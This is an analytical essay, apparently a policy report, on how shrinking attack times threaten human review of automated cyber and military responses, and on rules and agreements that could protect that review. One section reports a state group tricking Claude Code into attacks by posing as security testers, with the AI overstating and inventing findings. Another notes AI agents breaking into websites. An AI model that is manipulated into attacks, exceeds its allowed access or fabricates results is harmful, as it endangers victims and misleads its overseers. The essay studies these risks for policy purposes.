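The direction of the trend is more certain than its steepness. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, puts the mean time to exploit at minus 7 days. CrowdStrike found that 88 per cent of the attacks it observed in the first half of 2026 on flaws with published exploit code came within 48 hours of publication. This figure counts only attacks that had already happened, so it too leaves out the slow ones. As Tom's Hardware notes, the Clock tracks only publicly visible exploits, so state attackers may be faster than any of these figures suggest.

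These numbers give The Cipher Brief's argument about review less support than it needs. If most attacks arrive within 48 hours, a rule that every patch needs two days of approval does look dangerous, but a ten-minute approval would make little difference. If attackers use a flaw a week before anyone discloses it, there is no patch to approve during that week, so dropping the review would not help.

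### Twenty-nine minutes inside the network

Once intruders are inside a network, the times are closer to those of a military review. "Breakout time" is how long an intruder takes to move from the first computer to others. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that breakout time in criminal intrusions averaged 29 minutes in 2025, with the fastest taking 27 seconds. It called the average 65 per cent faster than the year before, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024.

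Suppose detection takes 10 minutes and isolating the first computer takes 2. At the 2024 average, the defender has 36 minutes to decide, which is enough for a 20-minute review. At the 2025 average, the defender has 17 minutes, so the same review would finish 3 minutes too late. Against the fastest intruder, detection alone would take too long.

Some criminal groups break in and then hand the access to another group, often for ransomware. Mandiant found that the median time before the hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher says the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the second group is ready as soon as it connects. The drop is therefore not clear evidence that machines are replacing people. The pattern appeared in only 9 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers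 are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Other attackers slowed down or hid for longer. The median time intruders spent in a network before detection rose from 11 days to 14, and in espionage cases it was 122 days. Kutscher adds that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most still came from basic human and organisational failures. When a defender takes two weeks to notice an intruder, a 20-minute review adds very little to the delay.

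### Attackers who kept their own reviewers

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had posed as security testers to trick the company's Claude Code software into attacking about 30 organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second.

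The attackers still had people approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one example, the AI worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes on review. In another, the AI spent 2 to 6 hours in a database and the person's review took 5 to 20 minutes. If the shorter reviews went with the shorter tasks, review took roughly 3 to 5 per cent of the total time, so dropping it would have made the attack only slightly faster.

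The reviewers also had to check Claude's findings, because Claude often overstated them and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The attack ran several operations a second, but each phase still took hours, so defenders might have had time to review a response if they had noticed the intrusion. Even so, a ten-minute review sets a defender back much more than an attacker, because the attacker can choose when to pause and the defender has to review within the warning window.

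The evidence comes from one company's view of its own product. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* described cybersecurity critics as sceptical.

### Eighty people against a learning program

In *Bounded Reasoning*, published in October 2026, Aref, Wei and Mandayam gave people and programs the same defensive task. They recruited 83 software and IT workers online to defend a simulated cloud system with six parts, and analysed results from the 80 who finished. In each of 40 rounds, the player chose one part to protect while an automated attacker chose one to attack. The attacker learned by trial and error, moving at random about two-thirds of the time in the first ten rounds but only 8 per cent of the time in the last ten.

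All the players saw the possible payoffs and the result of each round, and half also saw a forecast of where the attacker was likely to go. On average, players with the forecast protected 85.9 per cent of the data by value and those without it protected 85.3 per cent, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. In matched simulations against the same attacker, two automated defenders did better than the human players in rounds 11 to 20 but worse in the other three stages, including the last, when the attacker was most dangerous.

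Aref and colleagues treat the comparison between people and programs as descriptive only, and the gaps were small. The scoring rules also keep results close together, because an attacker can take at most one part per round. Still, there is no evidence here that the programs made clearly better choices.

The median player took about 9 seconds a round without the forecast and 6 with it, while the programs finished all 40 rounds in under a tenth of a second. The game waited for players to move, but an attacker who moved every second would have made six to nine moves in the time the median player took to make one. The experiment cannot show how much protection would remain against such an attacker.

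The players who saw the forecast may have judged more efficiently or followed it without much thought. Aref and colleagues could not tell which, because they never made the forecast wrong on purpose.

Players also tended to avoid a part they had just failed to protect. They chose it again in the next round 8 to 13 per cent of the time, less than the 17 per cent expected by chance. An attacker who noticed the habit might exploit it by striking the same part again. The study didn't test this, but the pattern suggests that an opponent could learn a reviewer's habits as well as the reviewer's timetable.

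### If a rival drops its review

In August 2016 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's top weapons buyer, warned that the United States might put itself at a disadvantage by insisting on human control if its adversaries let their robots fire without it. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, expected people and machines working together to beat machines without oversight. According to Hurst (2016), in *Should US Unleash War Robots?*, Kendall worried that this was too optimistic, and Army leaders replied that robots without human control would shoot civilians. They disagreed about how a state should respond to a rival whose machines make decisions faster, even if those decisions are worse.

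Whether a state should keep its review depends partly on what its rival does, so the choice can be treated as a game between two states, each of which either keeps a one-minute review or drops it. If a rival with a review attacks at the original speed and a rival without one attacks at the faster speed, the last table gives the losses.

| This state's choice | Loss if the rival keeps its review | Loss if the rival drops it |
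|---|---|---|
| Keep the review | 2.80 | 5.80 |
| Drop it | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Drop it, if being the only one to do so is worth 3 units | 2.00 | 5.00 |

In the first two rows, this state does better by keeping its review if the rival keeps its own, and by dropping it if the rival does. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both sides prefer the outcome in which both keep their reviews, and neither gains by dropping its review alone, but each needs some confidence that the other will keep its own. Here a state should keep its review unless it thinks there is more than a 73 per cent chance that the rival has dropped its own.

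A state may gain something by being the only one without a review, perhaps because it wins more of the small clashes. If that gain is worth 3 units, the state does better to drop its review whatever the rival does. It loses 2.00 instead of 2.80 if the rival keeps its review, and 5.00 instead of 5.80 if the rival drops it. Both sides therefore drop their reviews and lose 5.00 each, when they could have lost 2.80 each by keeping them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a state has an incentive to drop its review even if it is certain that the rival will keep its own.

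The switch between the two games comes at a gain of 2.20 units, but the assurance game becomes fragile well before that. With a gain of 1 unit, a state should drop its review if it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival has done so. With a gain of 2 units, a 20 per cent chance is enough. Suspicion can then lead a state to drop its review just as a real advantage would, particularly since the state would struggle to verify that its rival still keeps its own.

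With a ten-second review and no gain from being the only side to drop it, each side does better to keep its review whatever the rival does (2.62 against 5.00, and 3.70 against 5.00). In that case Work's optimism is justified, while Kendall's worry fits the one-minute review. If being the only side to drop review is worth 3 units, each side wants to drop its own only when the other keeps it, and the two may compete to be the one that drops it.

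These games leave out the harm that the rival's mistakes can also do to this state. Including it wouldn't change either side's best choice, because neither controls the other's errors, but it would make the outcome without reviews worse for both.

The assumption that a rival's review slows its attacks is also doubtful. A state that plans an attack can finish its review before it launches the first missile or program, and the spies who used Claude lost little time to review. If the rival attacks at the same speed with or without review, there is no reason to copy its choice, and the speed of its weapons is what matters. The games fit an action–reaction loop better, because each reply in the loop has to wait for the other side's reviewer.

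The case for dropping a review is strongest when the review is only a formality. The Cipher Brief gives the example of Microsoft's "digital escorts", staff in the United States who formally entered changes that engineers in China had written for US government cloud systems. The escorts often didn't understand the changes. A review like that adds delay without stopping any mistakes, so in the numerical example a one-minute version would lose 6.80 units, compared with 5.00 for no review. The Cipher Brief recommends either making the person's role genuine, by slowing the system or narrowing its task, or admitting that the system is autonomous and designing the controls accordingly.

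### What software cannot speed up

Automating the planning or guidance of an attack does not make the missiles fly faster. On Blair's timeline, the warning window for a Russian land-based missile attack is about 26 minutes because the missiles have to cross the distance, and it would be the same if Russian planners used software to design the attack in a minute instead of a month. Similarly, a missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears 10 kilometres from a ship takes 33 seconds to arrive, whatever is guiding it.

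Submarines close to the coast already cut the window to about 15 minutes, and faster missiles could shorten the window for other launches. A state that builds faster missiles makes its opponent's review harder, but it could do so without any automation.

Cyber attacks and lasers reach their targets almost instantly, so the speed of detection, choice and command matters most. Swarms at close range fall somewhere in between, because drones still have to fly but may not have far to go. Most of the evidence for shrinking review windows comes from computer networks, and it doesn't justify assuming the same rate of decline for missiles.

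Software could still reduce the time for a nuclear decision indirectly. A cyber attack that blinds or confuses warning sensors makes S longer while the missiles fly at their usual speed. On Blair's numbers, decision time is 7 minutes, so that much confusion about whether the sensors are working would use all of it. Software could also overload the defenders by coordinating more missiles at once.

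### Getting the minutes back

A defender who loses time to a faster attack can recover some of it by shortening the steps before and after human review. In the 12-minute example, cutting sensing from 3 minutes to 1 and execution from 5 to 3 raises decision time from 4 minutes to 8, so the 6-minute review fits again with 2 minutes to spare.

Security teams can start their review sooner if they act on weaker signs. Hand-offs between intruders are now so quick that Kutscher advises teams to treat a routine malware alert as a warning that a second, more dangerous intruder is about to arrive. This gives reviewers more cases, so it works only if there are enough reviewers or the cases are sorted well.

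Automatic containment can lengthen the window. If a system cuts off a suspect computer within the first minute and this delays the intruder by another 20 minutes, the window grows from 12 minutes to 32. With the same sensing and execution times, decision time is 24 minutes, which leaves 18 after the review. A person can use those minutes to decide whether to take harsher action, such as striking back at the attacker's network.

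Booker and Musman give a small model of how people can control containment without approving each action. Their network has four computers, two of which are targets. The defender earns 10 points for every step in which the targets are safe and loses 800 if an attacker takes one. The defender also loses 30 points for resetting one of the intermediate computers or 50 for resetting everything, and a reset shuts the attacker out for that step. Considering only one step, resetting an intermediate computer is worthwhile, if the reset is sure to work, once the chance of losing a target exceeds 30/800, or about 4 per cent.

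People set the scores in advance, and the software works out when to act, because even a tiny network with unreliable sensors can need a very complicated plan. Some of the plans Booker and Musman found had more than 100,000 decision points. A person could check the scores but not the plan, so it is important that the scores reflect what people care about, but Booker and Musman chose theirs somewhat arbitrarily.

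An opponent can also exploit containment by deliberately triggering it. In the same model, if an attacker could provoke a full reset at every step, the defender would lose a net 40 points each time. After 20 steps the defender would have lost 800 points, the same as the penalty for losing a target, even though the attacker had taken none. Limiting how often a system may isolate itself would help, as would isolating only small parts of it.

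Hardening instead makes a late response less harmful. Kutscher recommends keeping backups separate from the main network and in a form that intruders can't alter. If measures like this reduce a late response's added loss from 60 units to 20, the losses against the faster attacker are as follows.

| Review time | Loss before hardening | Loss after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 10 seconds | 3.70 | 2.90 |
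| 1 minute | 5.80 | 2.60 |
| 5 minutes | 6.25 | 2.25 |

The longest review is now the best, even though every response after it comes too late. A state in this position can withstand the attack, and switching off the automated response would lose only 2.00 units. It needs the fast system only if that system can tell real attacks from false ones much better than the one in the example.

Dispersing physical forces has a similar effect. If a state keeps its aircraft at ten bases instead of one, an attack on one base leaves most of the aircraft intact and alerts the other bases. Dispersal is expensive because each base needs fuel, guards and communications. It is best done in peacetime, when it is less likely to look like preparation for an attack.

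## Can rules and agreements protect review time?

If two rival states each suspect the other of having dropped human review, both may drop it and end up worse off. A shared rule could prevent this, but it would have to set a minimum review time, and each side would need a way to check that the other complied. Most current rules deal only with whether a person is involved.

### The rules in late 2026

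The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main American policy on weapons that select their own targets. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Those approvals come long before any warning of an attack, so they do not reduce the time available to decide on a response.

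The directive limits how long an engagement can last but requires no minimum time before a weapon fires. A weapon must finish an engagement within a period that fits its commander's intentions, or else stop or get further input from an operator. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart for officials and a new working group, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

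On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered a further revision within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the revision. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urges officials to tighten the definitions, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. Officials would need those definitions to know which weapons a minimum review time covered.

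American targeting doctrine may be moving away from human approval before action. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a revision approved in April 2026 has a chapter about the future in which AI starts actions while humans monitor them, which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. However, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

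Rules on nuclear weapons are firmer about the human role. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out such a decision. The Biden administration's 2024 rules on AI in national security banned agencies from removing that human from the loop. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, NSPM-11 replaced the memorandum behind those rules. The ban may therefore have lapsed, but the act does not depend on the memorandum.

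In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not define control. Blair thought a president's briefing could last only 30 seconds in some high-threat situations. A president who approved a launch after such a briefing would satisfy both the leaders' statement and the American rules.

UN General Assembly resolutions are not binding. One from December 2025 called for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI, and the United States and Russia voted against it. Another, on autonomous weapons, urged government experts in Geneva to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement. Their 2025 draft called for human judgement and control suited to the context, along with limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate.

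The newest commitment is oral. Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC afterwards that the two had agreed no major military operation should start "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Xinhua's summary, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control.

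| Commitment | A person? | Approval of each response? | A minimum time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes, through "human judgment" | No | No |
| US nuclear policy and law | Yes | Yes, the president's | No |
| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | Yes, for nuclear use | Implied | No |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command (2025) | Yes | Not specified | No |
| Geneva draft on autonomous weapons (2025) | Yes, suited to the context | No | No |
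| Trump–Xi understanding (2026) | Yes, for "major" operations | Not specified | No |

The word "major" also leaves a gap in the Trump–Xi understanding, because an action–reaction loop can start with one ship's gun or one drone, which nobody would call a major operation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

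### A five-second minimum

In 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement itself. The proposal appears in an essay addressed to Congress and has no legal force.

ARI bases the five seconds mainly on the studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. It presents this as a minimum, so commanders could require longer reviews where many civilians live nearby or the action would be hard to reverse. ARI argues that the delay would not be entirely new to the US military, because the Aegis and Patriot systems already leave their supervisors a few seconds and slow data links delay many other systems.

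A five-second review would prevent some mistakes, but probably not many. On the illustrative curve for a reviewer with only a screen, it would stop 13 per cent of wrong recommendations. In the expected-loss example, it would reduce the loss from 5.00 units to about 4.4 if it also made 1 per cent of responses to real attacks too late. A ten-second review by the same reviewer reduces the loss to 3.62.

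The delay would also slow an action–reaction loop, even if the reviewer never stopped anything. The clash with ten-second exchanges becomes 17 times as intense in five minutes. If one side added five seconds to each exchange, the clash would become about 7 times as intense in that time, and if both sides did, about 4 times.

ARI's wording would allow a review much shorter than five seconds. If ten recommendations appear together and their five-second countdowns run at the same time, the operator has only half a second for each. A rule that gave each recommendation its own five seconds would limit one operator to 12 a minute. The wording also requires only that time pass, so a weapon could fire without anyone's approval if nobody objected before the countdown ended.

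The five-second minimum would also not have changed the best-known failures, because the crews of the Patriot and the Vincennes, and even the hurried reviewers in Gaza, already had longer than that. It would matter more for future weapons that might otherwise leave no time for review.

### Who decides what is exempt?

ARI would exempt systems that intercept incoming munitions. Its examples are Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles from rockets and anti-tank missiles, and guns that shoot down artillery and mortar rounds. These systems have milliseconds or seconds to act, and they target projectiles already in flight. Directive 3000.09 similarly does not require the senior officials' approval for some supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks.

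The exemption is reasonable for intercepting mortar shells but risky where the same weapon can also hit an aircraft. The Patriot in Iraq fired because it had classified a British jet as an incoming missile. Under ARI's rule, that misclassification would have exempted the shot from the delay meant to guard against such mistakes.

An exemption based on the weapon and where it is used would avoid some of these problems. A vehicle's protection system that reaches only a few dozen metres could always be exempt, because it cannot hit an airliner. A long-range air-defence battery could lose its exemption whenever friendly or civilian aircraft were in range, however its software classified the target.

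ARI would also let operational commanders waive the delay. Some kind of waiver is probably unavoidable, because a law that forced a crew to wait while it was under attack would not last long. But commanders are most tempted to use a waiver in a crisis, when mistakes are most likely. Congress could reduce the damage by making waivers expire after a day or by requiring a written reason for each.

ARI concedes that a rival without a delay would gain an advantage in speed. How much this matters depends on the weapon. Five seconds is about 1 per cent of the seven minutes that a president has on Blair's timeline, and a smaller share of the time available for a planned strike on a building. Between two drone swarms a few hundred metres apart, five seconds could decide the fight. The delay would therefore be a greater disadvantage where five seconds might be the only review possible than where people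 already have time for a much longer one.

### Rockets that are still climbing

Rules that protect review time are hard to apply to boost-phase missile defence, which means destroying a missile while its engines are still burning, before it can release warheads and decoys. An intercontinental missile's engines burn for roughly three to five minutes, and an interceptor has to be close enough to reach it in that time.

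In an illustrative case, a missile's engines burn for 180 seconds, and sensors need 60 of them to detect the missile and work out its course. That leaves 120 seconds for both the decision and the interceptor's flight. An interceptor that travels 5 kilometres a second can cover 600 kilometres in that time if it launches at once.

| Review | Time left for flight | Reach | Interceptors needed in orbit |
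|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 s | 600 km | 100 |
| 5 seconds | 115 s | 575 km | 109 |
| 1 minute | 60 s | 300 km | 400 |

The number of interceptors needed rises quickly with review time because the area each one can cover depends on the square of its reach. A state that wants a minute of review must put four times as many weapons in orbit, while a five-second delay adds about 9 per cent.

It is unclear whether ARI's exemption should apply. The target is a projectile in flight, but at this stage it may still be rising over the country that launched it, and it may not be a weapon. A rocket carrying a satellite or astronauts also has a bright exhaust. If the defence shot down a space launch during a crisis, the other side might take it for the first move in a war. But a late decision could let a nuclear warhead through.

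People can do part of the review beforehand, as they do for a ship's guns. They might allow automatic fire only in wartime, only against launches from known missile fields, or only when many rockets rise at once. They could also exclude any launch the other side has announced, although a state could then disguise an attack as an announced test. This exclusion would be safest for a single rocket from a civilian spaceport.

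### Why a delay is hard to verify

Cold War treaties limited things that inspectors could count or measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20, but the two looked identical from outside, so experts built a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. AI systems have no comparable physical signature.

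A required review delay is hard to verify because it is only a few lines of software. An inspector could watch a battery wait five seconds before firing in a test, but the operators could remove the delay that evening and restore it before the next visit. A wartime setting could also switch it off automatically. A missile silo takes far longer to build or dismantle, so satellites have many chances to detect the work.

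Showing the software to inspectors would not solve the problem. The code that contains the delay may also contain the weapon's rules for recognising targets, which would help an opponent deceive it. Inspectors would also need proof that the weapon runs the same code in the field. A state that proves its weapon always waits one minute also reveals to its opponent that an attack can go unanswered for that long.

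Building the limits into hardware is one possible answer. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an extra processor that could produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done or will do. Rival blocs might each supply one of two such processors and have the device lock itself if their outputs differed, so that neither side would need to trust the other's design.

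Aarne and Petrie list several ways to defeat the scheme, such as tampering with the devices, corrupting their manufacture or stockpiling chips that lack the extra processor. They suggest testing one in a thousand finished devices in great detail. If 1,000 devices had been altered, this would have about a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. If only ten had been altered, the chance would be about 1 per cent, and ten could be enough for a battery of weapons.

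The scheme also targets the most powerful AI chips, and Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered computing would escape it. A program that fires a missile without waiting needs very little computing power. Hardware guarantees may one day help police the training of large AI systems, but they are poorly suited to a five-second timer.

A delay that depends on physical work would be easier to inspect. For example, if a crew has to carry a firing key from another building, an observer can see the building. Such a procedure is slow and clumsy, so it suits nuclear missiles far better than air defence.

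### Measures that both sides can see

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, because governments are still working out how they want to use the technology. They point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. Several older measures of this kind give more warning time or make false alarms less likely, without requiring access to the other side's software.

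| Measure | Effect on time or alarms | Can the other side see it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping forces apart | Lengthens W | Yes, on radar | Hard to agree in disputed waters |
| Storing warheads away from missiles | Lengthens the opponent's W | Partly | Danger of a race to reload |
| Announcing launches | Fewer false alarms | Yes, when the launch matches the notice | The notice may not reach the crew |
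| Hotlines | Alarms clear sooner | Yes, when someone answers | Either side can stop answering |
| Rules for encounters at sea and in the air | Fewer false alarms | Yes | Crews can ignore them |

A required minimum distance between opposing forces may be the most useful of these measures for autonomous weapons. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes 200 seconds to cover 10 kilometres but only 20 seconds to cover one. If sensing and response together take 15 seconds, a 10-kilometre gap leaves 185 seconds for a decision, while a one-kilometre gap leaves five. Each side can measure the gap with its own radar, and a breach warns the other side. A minimum distance therefore protects review time better than a promise to review. It would not help against cyber attacks or lasers.

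Launch notices also require little trust. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. A notice is useful only if it reaches the people watching for launches. Norway had announced its research rocket before the 1995 false alarm, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews.

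Incident agreements can ban behaviour that looks like an attack. The 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. The same rule could help with automated defences, since software is likely to treat a launcher swinging towards its ship as a threat.

The United States and China have had rules for air and sea encounters since 2014. At talks in Shanghai in November 2026, their militaries reviewed how the rules had worked over the past year, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The rules were written for human crews, and extending them to uncrewed ships and aircraft would be a modest next step.

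Communicating by hotline takes minutes, so hotlines suit a missile warning better than a clash between swarms. They also depend on political goodwill, and a hotline that one side closes to show anger is likely to be closed in the kind of crisis it was meant for. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, Beijing suspended a hotline with Washington in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to revive it in November 2023, but actual contacts were limited.

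### The argument over de-alerting

De-alerting, such as storing warheads apart from missiles, means a state needs more time to launch, and it can also give the state's opponent more warning. If a state needs six hours to put warheads back on its missiles, and satellites detect the work after one hour, its opponent has five hours of warning before the first launch, plus the missiles' half-hour flight. If both states store their warheads separately, each gives the other more warning.

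Supporters of taking nuclear forces off alert mainly want protection against false alarms. The Canberra Commission, a panel that the Australian government set up, argued in 1996 that doing so would greatly reduce the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Ford cites estimates that in the late Cold War, the United States could launch about 90 per cent of its Minuteman missiles within three minutes of an order, and the Soviet Union up to 80 per cent of its force in the same time. By some accounts, both countries still kept about a third of their arsenals ready to launch in 2008.

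Ford, who argues for the deterrence side, says that measures to prevent an accidental nuclear war can increase the risk of a deliberate one. US officials have refused to rule out launch on warning, apparently because the uncertainty complicates Russian planning and so strengthens deterrence. De-alerting would remove that uncertainty, and in a crisis it could start a race to make the weapons ready again.

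He also thinks the debate focuses on the wrong thing, because high alert is dangerous only when leaders have very little warning and believe they would lose by waiting. He therefore prefers forces and command networks that can survive an attack.

Past false alarms don't settle whether the safeguards work, because each one that ended harmlessly can be taken as proof either that they do or that luck has held so far. Ford borrows the political scientist Scott Sagan's phrase for this problem, "the catch 22 of close calls". Ford adds that many officials distrust de-alerting because its supporters often present it as a step towards abolishing nuclear weapons, so these officials doubt that it is meant to be compatible with deterrence.

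Barrett and colleagues' median estimate of the risk of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia was 0.9 per cent a year, with a crisis about once in 50 years. If de-alerting removed two-thirds of that risk, it would lower it by 0.6 percentage points a year. By a rough calculation, de-alerting would then do more harm than good only if it raised the chance of a deliberate attack in each crisis by more than 30 percentage points. If leaders never believe warnings in calm times, the median estimate is 0.3 per cent a year and the threshold falls to 10 points.

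Both limits look high, which favours de-alerting. But they depend on Barrett and colleagues' guesses about how leaders would behave, and on the assumptions that an accidental war is as bad as a deliberate one and that the number of crises is fixed. If the accident risk is a tenth of the estimate, a rise of one to three points per crisis would cancel the benefit, and nobody could rule that out.

Taking only the silo missiles off alert would avoid much of the dispute. As long as enough submarines remained at sea and could receive orders, an opponent would gain little by attacking during a race to reload the silos. Submarines are designed to stay hidden at sea, so neither side could check whether the other had taken its submarine missiles off alert anyway.

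Any agreement would need new inspection arrangements. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

### The US–China channel

In late September 2026, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "SI" for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. UA.News reports that this work is meant to produce a memorandum.

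The announcement did not explain how the channel would work. An investor quoted by AFP in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end. Review time also depends on how quickly that person must answer. A channel staffed only in office hours could help explain an intrusion from the previous week, but would be no use if a missile warning came outside those hours.

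The same article gives an example of what the channel could be for. OpenAI had acknowledged that its autonomous agents broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that a similar intrusion into sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. Neither government would have ordered it, and the victim's automated defences might already be responding. A quick message could explain that nobody intended the intrusion, which the victim's own sensors cannot show, though the victim would still have to decide whether to believe it.

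American and Chinese military officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. According to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), they discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. A Pentagon principal director led the American side and a senior colonel led the Chinese side, so neither could commit a government to much. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) reports that China's defence ministry described it as the group's fourth meeting. Neither side announced a finished memorandum.

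Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgement in command. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Global Times. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue held its promised November session separately from the summit, or whether anyone staffs the incident channel yet. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
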